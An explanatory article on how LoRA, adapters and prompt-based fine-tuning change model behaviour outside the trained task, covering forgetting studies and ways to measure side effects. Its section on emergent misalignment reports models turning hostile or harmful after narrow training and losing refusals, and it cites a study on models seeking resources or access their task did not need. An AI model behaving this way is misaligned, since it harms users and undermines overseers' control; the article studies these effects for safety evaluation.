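# Side effects of parameter-efficient fine-tuning on behaviour outside the trained task

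## What does parameter-efficient fine-tuning change, and what counts as a side effect?

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers set the weights in a long first round of training on general text, and usually add a round that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training after that, on a much smaller set of examples, to make the model good at one task or answer in one format. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

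Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as the original weights plus a change that contains just as many numbers. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, that means storing another 350 gigabytes for every task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids this by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of parameters, most often newly added ones. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library of that name, describes the general method as keeping parameters Θ frozen while adjusting a small set Φ to minimise the error on the new examples. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred versions of GPT-3 made this way need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

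Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour even though the original weights stay frozen. A change counts as a side effect if it occurs where the developer did not want one.

### Where each method acts

Most current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. Every token enters as a vector of numbers called its embedding. In the attention part, weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value passes to the first. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Parameter-efficient methods differ in where in this process they make changes.

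LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works on the weight matrices. For a frozen matrix W0 with d rows and k columns, it trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is a small number. The model then computes with

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

The constant α scales the trained change. B starts at zero, so at the first step of training the model behaves exactly like the base model. The number of trained parameters for one matrix is r times the sum of its input and output widths (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8192 = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The product BA still has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, so it can change every entry of W0.

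Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, but later users often adapt more. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained some models with LoRA on only the query and value matrices and others with LoRA on all the linear layers. After training, an operator can add the scaled BA to W0, so the model runs no slower than the original, and can later subtract it to recover W0.

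Bottleneck adapters, which predate LoRA, add new layers between a model's existing ones. In the design from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), each new module reduces a token's vector from d numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original vector. A module has 2md + d + m parameters, and every Transformer layer gets two modules, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. With BERT-large, a 330-million-parameter model widely used for text classification, these adapters averaged 80.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while adding only 3.6% more parameters per task. Adapters slow the model down because their layers can't be merged into the existing ones. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20 to 30% for GPT-2 medium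 on single short inputs, and much less with large batches. The word "adapter" originally meant this design, but it now covers any separately stored set of trained weights that a developer adds to a frozen model, including LoRA.

IA3 trains even fewer parameters. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), Liu, Tam and colleagues train a few vectors in each layer, and the model multiplies its keys, values and inner feed-forward activations by them, entry by entry. Entries above one amplify a signal, and entries between zero and one dampen it. All entries start at one, so here too training begins from the base model's behaviour. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts the number of trained parameters at about 0.02% of the total in T0-3B, a model with three billion. On small training sets with T0-3B, IA3 was the only method in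 Liu, Tam and colleagues' comparison that was more accurate than full fine-tuning.

The remaining methods are prompt-based and train vectors that the model processes as if they were part of its input or context. Prompt tuning (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*) only adds a short sequence of trained vectors before the embedded input. For the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, a five-vector prompt has 20,480 trained parameters. Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*) adds trained vectors at every layer, and the tokens that follow attend to them as if they were real tokens. On GPT-2, these vectors amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameter count.

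P-tuning, introduced by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) in *GPT Understands, Too*, uses a template to place trained vectors among the words of the input. A small network generates these vectors during training and is discarded afterwards. Results reported for P-tuning may not come from a frozen model. The researchers froze the base weights in their tests of factual knowledge, but trained them along with the prompt vectors in their tests on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

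Lester and colleagues distinguish adapters, which change the function that the network applies to its input, from prompt tuning, which leaves the function unchanged and adds to the input. They expected this difference to make prompt tuning less prone to overfitting, and they had some evidence. T5 models that learned question answering from Wikipedia passages had an F1 score (overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of 66.8 on textbook questions after prompt tuning and 54.3 after full fine-tuning. This doesn't show that prompt-based methods have fewer side effects in general, because the comparison didn't include adapters and measured only accuracy on a related task. For refusals of harmful requests, later work suggests that prompt-based methods do more damage than LoRA or IA3.

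### How common the methods are

In that later work, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) first collected metadata for 834,963 models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models. They then picked out the models tagged for parameter-efficient fine-tuning and retrieved 49,982 valid adapter configuration files.

| Method | Where it acts | Configurations | Share |
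|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Weight matrices in attention and feed-forward parts | 48,007 | 96.0% |
| Prompt tuning | In front of the embedded input | 640 | 1.3% |
| Prefix tuning | Context at every layer | 608 | 1.2% |
| P-tuning | Within the input template | 448 | 0.9% |
| IA3 | Keys, values and inner feed-forward activations | 100 | 0.2% |

Bottleneck adapters are not in the top five, perhaps partly because the filter caught only repositories with the tag and file format of Hugging Face's own library, and people also train adapters with other software. The count also covers only public uploads, so it gives a hobbyist's fifty experiments the same weight as fifty products and omits companies' private adapters. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap of 48,007 to 640. In practice, a question about the side effects of parameter-efficient fine-tuning is mostly a question about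 LoRA, and a finding about prompt tuning applies to few of the modules that people share.

### The parts of a deployed system

An online shop runs a support assistant. Its developers take an open model that already follows instructions and train a LoRA adapter on old support tickets so that the assistant answers in JSON, a structured text format that the shop's other programs can process. The prompt includes the rule that customers may return goods for a refund within 30 days. Some months later, the shop shortens the period to 14 days and edits the prompt to match. The assistant can also query the order database. The training tickets contain last year's prices.

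Several separate things shape what this assistant does. The base weights supply its general command of language and whatever facts and habits it picked up in earlier training. The adapter is a separate file, and Hugging Face's documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how developers load, switch and delete such files without changing the base model. The refund rule is policy text in the prompt, which anyone at the shop can read and change in a minute. Retrieved documents, such as a page from the current price list, are further text added when a customer asks something. The order database is a tool, a program outside the model that runs when the model requests it. Its permissions, such as whether the assistant may look up one customer's orders or everyone's, are set in the shop's software.

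The adapter is the only item on that list that training changes. Training cannot edit the refund rule, update the price list, or give the assistant access to records that the software withholds. But it can change what the model does with all of these. After training, the assistant may follow the 14-day rule in its prompt, or it may keep promising 30 days even though the rule is still there. It may answer from memory instead of querying the database, or query it with the wrong order number.

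Prompt-based methods make it easier to confuse the trained module with the policy text, because both reach the model as context. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* distinguishes hand-written "hard" prompts from trained "soft" ones, and notes that people cannot read the soft ones because their vectors don't match real words. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to their trained vectors, they found sensible clusters around single vectors but little meaning in the sequence as a whole. So if training encodes a 30-day rule in a soft prompt, the shop cannot correct it by finding and editing a sentence.

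Merging a LoRA adapter into the base weights leaves the running model with a single set of weights, so the adapter's change is no longer stored separately in the model. The change can still be separated if someone keeps a copy of the adapter matrices B and A. A team that discards them and has no copy of the base model can no longer compare the merged model with the original.

### Target task and side effect

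A side effect is a change from the base model's behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the target task, so identifying one requires testing both models. Suppose a shop's fine-tuned assistant reveals one customer's address to another. If the base model does the same with the same prompt, the shop has a serious problem, but the adapter did not create it.

The definition also requires someone to specify the target task, which the training objective doesn't do. Hu and colleagues write the objective as a sum over every token of every example answer, all weighted equally. The opening brace of a JSON object counts toward the total, and so do the "30" in "30 days" and each digit of last year's price. The developers wanted the model to learn the JSON format, but the examples also included the refund period and prices because those were in the tickets.

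For the shop, answering an ordinary support question in JSON is the target task. Using JSON when a customer asks for a plain letter to show her bank is a side effect, known as format specialisation. Continuing to promise 30 days after the prompt has been changed to 14 would also be a side effect, provided the base model follows the edited prompt. The base model probably never learned the shop's prices, so it would have had to look them up or reply that it couldn't give them. If the assistant now states a price from memory, it has learned that price in training, and the side effect is that it uses the memorised price when it should query the database.

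In some cases, the developers have to decide whether a change counts as a side effect. Support tickets are short, so the assistant will probably become terse. The shop may want that, or it may frustrate customers with complicated problems. A side effect also doesn't have to be harmful. The assistant might pick up a politeness from the old tickets that nobody asked for. Writing down the target task before training keeps people from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was intended.

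### Lost abilities and changed habits

When a fine-tuned model stops doing something, it may have lost the ability, or it may have kept the ability but stopped using it in some situations. If the assistant has stopped querying the order database, the shop can tell it to run a query for a specific order. A correct query would show that the model still has the ability and that training changed when the model uses it. A clearer instruction in the prompt might then fix the problem. If the assistant can no longer write a valid query, the shop will probably have to retrain the adapter or remove it.

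Freezing the original weights doesn't rule out side effects while the adapter is switched on, which is how the shop's customers use the model. Houlsby and colleagues say that a model with adapters has "perfect memory of previous tasks", and this is right in their setting, because each task has its own module and the shared weights never change. Removing the shop's adapter would likewise restore every old ability.

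A low score is also weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. Liu, Zheng and colleagues asked BERT-base, a model with 109 million parameters, where things are located. It got 31% of the answers right with one wording of the question and 51% with another, with no change to its weights. On a broader set of facts, P-tuning raised the score of a frozen 11-billion-parameter model, MegatronLM, from 23% with hand-written prompts to 64%. The researchers conclude that the trained vectors drew out knowledge that was already in the model. Some of the gain may instead have come from the vectors learning which answers tend to be right, since they were trained on questions much like the test questions. The difference between BERT-base's scores is harder to explain away, because it came from wording alone.

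Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a setting closer to the shop's. They used LoRA on four instruction-following models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, and some of their training sets required only a multiple-choice letter or a yes or no. Models trained on these sets sometimes gave the same kind of one-letter or one-word answer to unrelated questions about dangerous topics. Llama Guard 3, an automated safety judge, marked many of these answers from one of the Qwen models as unsafe. The researchers think the judge misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

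They are surely right about the judge. It is less certain that the models had lost a capability, because a model that can still write good paragraphs but has acquired a strong habit of answering "B" would produce the same output. Asking the fine-tuned model for full sentences, perhaps with an example in the prompt, would help distinguish the two. If the sentences return, the training changed a habit. If they don't, some other prompt might still bring them back, so the loss of an ability is much harder to establish than a change in its use.

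## Why can a small trained module change behaviour it was not trained on?

While an adapter is switched on, the model applies it to every token. The shop's assistant uses the same two matrices, B and A, for a support question, a request for a poem and the refund rule in its own prompt. Standard LoRA has no step that compares an input with the training examples and skips the adapter when they differ. Training doesn't add one either, because the objective measures only the example answers. Two adapters that do equally well on support tickets therefore get the same score, even if one of them ruins the model's poems.

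### A rank-one example

The smallest LoRA update has rank one. It consists of two vectors, a and b, and for an input x it adds b(a·x) to the output of the frozen matrix. The dot product a·x measures how far x points in the direction of a, and this number determines how much of b the update adds.

If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), then for a training input of (1, 0), a·x is 1 and the update adds (0, 2), the intended change. For an unrelated input x = (0.5, 0.87), at about 60 degrees to the training input, a·x is 0.5, so the update adds 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1). This input gets half of the full change although nothing like it appeared in training. Only inputs at a right angle to a, such as (0, 1), get no change.

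An adapter of rank r responds to its input along at most r directions. For a matrix with 4096 inputs and an adapter of rank 16, the input can therefore vary in at least 4080 dimensions without changing the adapter's output. Two random vectors of length 4096 are also nearly at right angles to each other. In principle, an adapter trained on support tickets could affect those and almost nothing else. But the vectors inside a language model are far from random. The same layers produce all of them, and a support question and a request for a poem share a language, a grammar and the fact that both are requests. How much their vectors overlap at a given layer has to be measured, but there is no reason to expect the overlap to be zero.

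The example also shows why the number of trained parameters doesn't reliably indicate the size of the change. With b = (0, 20) instead of (0, 2), the update still has four parameters but shifts the output for the unrelated input ten times as far. Even a small shift can change which token the model produces when two are almost equally likely, and that token then becomes input for the next one. For example, a reply that starts with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" will probably continue differently.

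Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, link an adapter's strength, measured by its singular values, to how much the base model forgets. A rank-one update has only one singular value, the length of a times the length of b, which is 2 in the example. They approximate how well the changed weights still fit the original training data and derive an upper limit on that fit, which falls as the singular values grow. The limit depends on the direction in which changing the weights affects the fit least. In a large network that effect is probably close to zero, so the theorem may guarantee very little in practice. Their experiment is more persuasive. When they trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, with LoRA to rate the similarity of sentences, the adapter's singular values grew and the model got worse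 at predicting text from BookCorpus, part of its original training data.

### What a trained prefix does to attention

Prompt-based methods don't change the weight matrices, so the rank-one example doesn't describe them directly. But *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed that prefix tuning does something very similar to adapters.

In one attention head, the model gives every earlier token a score for the current query, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to get the attention weights. Call the sum of these exponentials Z_C for the ordinary tokens (the content) and Z_P for the prefix vectors. Without a prefix, the head outputs h, the weighted average of the content's values. Let p be the same kind of average for the prefix's values alone. With the prefix present, one total covers both groups, and the output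 is

(Z_C h + Z_P p) / (Z_C + Z_P) = (1 − λ)h + λp, where λ = Z_P / (Z_C + Z_P)

The new output is a mix of the old output and the prefix's own values, and λ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. Suppose three content tokens have exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix vector with an exponential of 10 takes half the attention (λ = 0.5), and the content weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which keeps their ratios the same. An exponential is never zero, so λ is never zero, and the prefix has some effect on every input. The refund rule in the shop's prompt is content too, so a trained prefix reduces the direct attention to that rule by the same factor as for the other content.

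Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix cannot change the relative attention a head gives to content tokens, as long as the inputs to that head stay the same. If the word "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can make it attend more to another word in the sentence than to "salad". A prefix of one vector can only push the head's output towards one fixed vector, and a longer prefix can push it only within a space with one dimension per prefix vector. Full fine-tuning has neither limit because it can change the query and key matrices. LoRA can change them too, but only by a low-rank update.

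Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning worked, but prefix tuning failed because the attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach it a task that needs new attention patterns.

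An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* described methods such as prompting and prefix-tuning as strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 version describes them as potentially less expressive. The same researchers had already built a transformer, with specially chosen weights, in which a single trained vector can produce any desired output sequence. Their follow-up is titled *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). The limits of a prefix therefore depend on the model it is used with, and proofs about specially built transformers don't establish what a prefix can do to an ordinary one.

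*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the common reading that prefix tuning leaves attention patterns unchanged. In its experiments with language models, prefixes changed the patterns considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, the fixed ratios hold within one layer, compared with the same layer without its prefix. A prefix in a lower layer changes that layer's output, which changes the queries, keys and values in every layer above. By the top of a deep model, the attention pattern over the content can be quite different.

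In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) find a related limit using a Bayesian analysis. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that infers what kind of text it is reading from the text so far. The best prompt is the one that conditions this predictor most usefully for the target task, but for some tasks no prompt is good enough and only changing the weights works.

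None of this does much to prevent side effects, because prefixes are good at bringing out skills the model already has. A model needs no new skill to answer tersely, ignore a rule in its prompt or comply with a request it used to refuse. It learned how people do all of these things from its original training text.

### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities as it learns a new task. One might expect small modules to cause less of it. Li and Liang found that prefix tuning and bottleneck adapters did better than full fine-tuning on topics absent from the training data. They suspected that preserving the original weights helped, but left the reason as an open question. Later studies measured forgetting directly for LoRA.

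*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on all the weight matrices of each layer. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction training, on code or mathematics, after searching for a good learning rate for each method. For each subject, they tried both raw text, up to 20 billion tokens, and question-and-answer sets of roughly 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

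| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, questions and answers | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Code, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |

LoRA retained much more than full fine-tuning did after training on code, but hardly any more after training on mathematics. Part of the advantage came from learning less. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, LoRA at rank 64 solved 41.7% after four passes through the question-and-answer data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's score and still forgot less, so learning less can't fully explain the advantage on code. For the mathematics questions, Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

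Out of 50 attempts at each programming problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct programs than the base model, with LoRA in between. A multiple-choice test wouldn't detect this loss of variety.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, studied how forgetting grows during LoRA training. Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 7B chat, which already had instruction and safety training, at six LoRA ranks from 8 to 256. The training data was either OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or 100 news articles from September 2023. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the base model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. This measure counts any departure from the base model as forgetting, whether or not the base model was right.

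Forgetting rose linearly as the loss on the training task fell. A 0.1 fall in loss went with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 for OpenOrca and about 0.11 for the news articles. The line fitted well for all ranks together, so Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer who wants a given level of performance on the new task can't avoid the forgetting by training fewer parameters or stopping early. However, the experiments varied only the data, the rank and the number of steps, and other settings also matter.

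Accuracy can stay nearly the same after fine-tuning even when many of the model's answers change. After training on OpenOrca, a model gave a different answer from the base model on 32.8% of the questions in ARC, the same school science questions that Biderman and colleagues used, but its accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. It got many questions right that the base model had got wrong, and many wrong that the base model had got right, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out.

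Refusals also fell. Of 50 harmful requests, the chat model refused 32, the rank-8 model trained on news refused 24, and the rank-8 model trained on OpenOrca refused 16. The sample is small and Kalajdzievski judged the replies by hand, but neither fine-tuned model refused a request that the chat model had accepted.

### A large difference that may be too good

The largest reported advantage for LoRA comes from Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*. Pandey trained the small model BERT-base on four sentence-classification tasks in sequence and measured how far accuracy on each earlier task fell from its level right after training on that task. Over five runs, the average drop was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA at rank 8. But after all four tasks, the fully fine-tuned models were more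 accurate on average, at 64.5% against 59.5% for LoRA.

Adding the forgotten points back to those averages gives the scores right after training, which average about 79% for full fine-tuning and about 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common of the two answers would also score about 60% on these four tests, so the LoRA models seem to have learned almost nothing that they could later forget. A likely reason is that Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs one about ten times higher.

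A longer run with six tasks fits this suspicion. Average forgetting under LoRA was only 5.6 points, but one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, lost about 36. About 68% of that task's test pairs have the same label, so a model that switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other would lose almost exactly that much. Pandey acknowledges the trade-off with accuracy and warns that a low average can hide large losses on single tasks. The study also found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen, whether or not the trainable ones belonged to LoRA, and Pandey credits the freezing itself. That may be right, but a model with almost everything frozen also learns less, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

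### How LoRA and full fine-tuning differ inside the weights

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of unequal learning in much of its work by comparing models with the same accuracy on the new task. It then examined how their weights had changed.

Shuttleworth and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces like the b(a·x) of the earlier example. Each piece responds to one direction in the input, adds one direction to the output and has a singular value that gives its strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong pieces. LoRA often added strong new pieces whose directions resembled none of the original ones, which they named "intruder dimensions". Formally, a piece is an intruder if the cosine similarity between its singular vector and every singular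 vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Intruders appeared in RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16 and in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent at rank 2048 in Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics.

Models with more intruders forgot more. Across RoBERTa models trained with different learning rates and for different lengths of time, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. Longer and more aggressive training could cause both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of the strongest intruder in each weight matrix without any retraining. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by 0.1%. Weakening original pieces of similar strength instead made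 forgetting worse.

This is the best evidence on the mechanism, because it shows that much of the forgetting comes from a part of the update that is hardly needed for the new task. It also qualifies the straight line in Kalajdzievski's results, because two LoRA models with the same accuracy on the new task can forget very different amounts, depending on the learning rate and on the constant α that scales the update. At high learning rates, the RoBERTa models trained with LoRA forgot more than the fully fine-tuned one.

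Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite of Pandey when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a fresh one for the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster as training went on, and each new task added its own intruder dimensions. This result deserves more weight than the BERT result because the LoRA models had clearly learned the first task. If a team retrains its assistant every few months, it matters whether each round starts from the original base model or merges another adapter on top of the earlier ones.

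### Emergent misalignment

In the extreme case, narrow training makes a model misbehave well outside the trained task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the answers didn't mention. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. LoRA training on the same data had a similar but weaker effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

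The training data in these experiments was harmful, unlike the data in work on support tickets, mathematics or news. The effect seems to depend on that harm, because it disappeared when Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security class. The experiments on emergent misalignment therefore show how far a narrow change can spread, but do not estimate how often harmless fine-tuning goes wrong.

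Even a very small module can cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice and similar data, and produced the effect with a single rank-one LoRA adapter on one matrix in one layer. This adapter is a two-vector update like the one in the earlier example, with about 19,000 trained numbers in a model of 14 billion parameters.

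Most explanations assume that the model already had a general tendency to misbehave, which training only had to strengthen. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used nine rank-one adapters on a Qwen model. Six of them contributed to misbehaviour in general and two mainly to bad advice on the training topic. They also extracted a direction from one misaligned model's internal activity, and removing it from models trained on other data made those models behave much better. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a comparable feature in GPT-4o, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* calls a "toxic persona".

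*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, suggests why training strengthens the general tendency when the data only calls for bad medical advice. The researchers could train a model to give bad advice on medicine alone, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution fitted the training data better for an update of a given size, and random disturbances affected it less. If this holds more widely, training on narrow data sometimes has broad side effects because a general change can fit the data with a smaller update.

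Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training and exposes bad behaviour that was already there, rather than creating new behaviour. This is hard to distinguish from fine-tuning that strengthens a bad tendency, because both can produce the same answers. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, questions the size of the effect. Nine Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% before. The rate was about twice as high when the prompt required JSON as when it asked for ordinary prose.

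### What to expect from a trained module

These mechanisms support a few predictions. Side effects can occur on any input while the module is active, so tests close to the target task will miss some of them. They should grow with the strength of the update, which can't be determined from the rank alone. Accuracy scores will understate them, since a model can change a third of its answers and lose only two points of accuracy. A trained prefix should have more direct influence on a short question than on a long document, because its share of attention shrinks as the content grows.

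Predicting which behaviour will change is much harder. Nobody can yet look at the vectors a and b and tell whether an adapter will weaken refusals or make the assistant ignore its refund rule. The forgetting studies don't solve this problem, because they mostly measured performance on science questions, sentence classification and the prediction of ordinary text, in models of seven billion parameters or fewer. Kalajdzievski's test with 50 harmful requests is the exception, but none of these studies tested whether a model still follows a policy in its prompt. Many also trained for far longer than a developer who only wants valid JSON would need to. Models tend to learn the format early in training, so a short run may have different side effects from those recorded in these experiments.

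## How are side effects measured?

Developers can't see an adapter's side effects in its weights, so they give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same inputs and compare the answers. If they do this carelessly, they can miss a large side effect or find one that doesn't exist.

### The basic comparison

The shop would start by writing prompts that go beyond ordinary support tickets. Some would ask for a plain letter, some for another customer's address, and some for help with a crime. Others would ask about refunds under several versions of the refund policy. The shop can use these to measure the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the model's decision changes correctly when only the policy text changes. To test whether the model uses retrieved documents, the shop can supply a price list that contradicts the old tickets.

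The evaluator runs every prompt with the adapter on and with it off, keeping everything else the same. The policy text has to match word for word. The tools have to return the same results both times, because a new entry in the order database could change an answer even if the adapter had no effect. The decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, also have to match. The best known is temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it picks more randomly, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

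Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can switch this off, which can change how large a side effect appears in tests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used LoRA at rank 16 to train Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, some with subtly harmful answers, and then asked the model whether it would take resources or access that its task didn't need. With reasoning on, a version trained on 75% harmful answers did about as well as a version trained only on correct ones. With reasoning off, it gave the right answer 30 percentage points less often, although its weights were the same. Reasoning may not hide the side effects of harmless training in this way. Still, a company that tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money hasn't tested the assistant in the setting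 it now uses.

Studies of side effects should also report accuracy on the target task, because an adapter that has learned nothing will probably have no side effects either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. LoRA raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 68%, and the share of harmful answers to unsafe prompts rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. With SafeLoRA, a safeguard that alters the LoRA update after training, the share of harmful answers was only 2.5%, but the model solved just under 50% of the problems, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

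Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets an adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Runs with different seeds therefore produce different adapters from the same tickets. To find out whether one adapter is fit for use, the shop only needs to test that adapter thoroughly. Testing a claim that LoRA in general weakens refusals, or that one safeguard works better than another, requires several adapters trained with different seeds.

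### Output divergence

A developer can also measure how far the model's probabilities have moved, without deciding which answers are right. Kalajdzievski's measure of forgetting uses the probability q that the fine-tuned model gives, at each point in a text, to the next token the base model predicts. The score is the average of −ln q over the text. For example, −ln q is 0.22 when q is 0.8 and 1.61 when q is 0.2. Even an unchanged model scores above zero, because the base model is rarely certain of its own prediction, so the score is only meaningful when compared with the base model's own.

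A close relative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, uses the probabilities of all possible tokens. If the base model gives token i the probability p_i and the fine-tuned model gives it q_i, the divergence at that point is

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

and it is zero only when the two models agree completely.

A developer can compute both measures on any text, without correct answers, provided the model's probabilities are available. The measures also detect changes that don't show up in accuracy. Kalajdzievski points out that a model that did badly on a test before fine-tuning has little accuracy to lose, however much its answers change. To find side effects, the developer should use text from outside the target task, since the shop wants its assistant's behaviour on support tickets to change.

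Divergence can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. Suppose a shop's prompt gives customers 14 days for refunds, and where the reply states the number of days, the base model gives "14" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence at that token is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Now suppose training also makes a harmless change, shifting the first word of the reply from "Hello" to "Hi" with the same four probabilities. The divergence there is also about 1.15, even though only the refund error costs the shop money.

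The average can also hide a serious change. If the wrong refund period is the only difference in a 100-token reply, it raises the average divergence by just 0.011. The shop would do better to sort its test prompts by their largest single-token divergence and have someone read the answers with the highest values.

### A worked example

To find out whether the adapter does harm, the shop has to count failures. Suppose it has 500 prompts that test one rule, such as never revealing other customers' addresses. The base model breaks the rule 10 times and the fine-tuned model 30 times.

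| | Fine-tuned model follows the rule | Fine-tuned model breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base model follows the rule | 466 | 24 |
| Base model breaks the rule | 4 | 6 |

The failure rate rises from 2% to 6%, a difference of 4 points. To work out how precise this figure is, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the difference on each prompt instead of the two totals. A prompt scores +1 if only the fine-tuned model fails, −1 if only the base model fails, and 0 if both do the same. The 500 scores have an average of (24 − 4)/500 = 0.04 and a variance of 0.0545. The standard error is the square root of 0.0545/500, which is 0.0104, so the 95% confidence interval is

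0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0104

or about 2 to 6 percentage points.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Only 28 prompts had different outcomes for the two models, and they split 24 to 4. If training had made no difference, each of these prompts would be equally likely to count against either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 5,500 tries.

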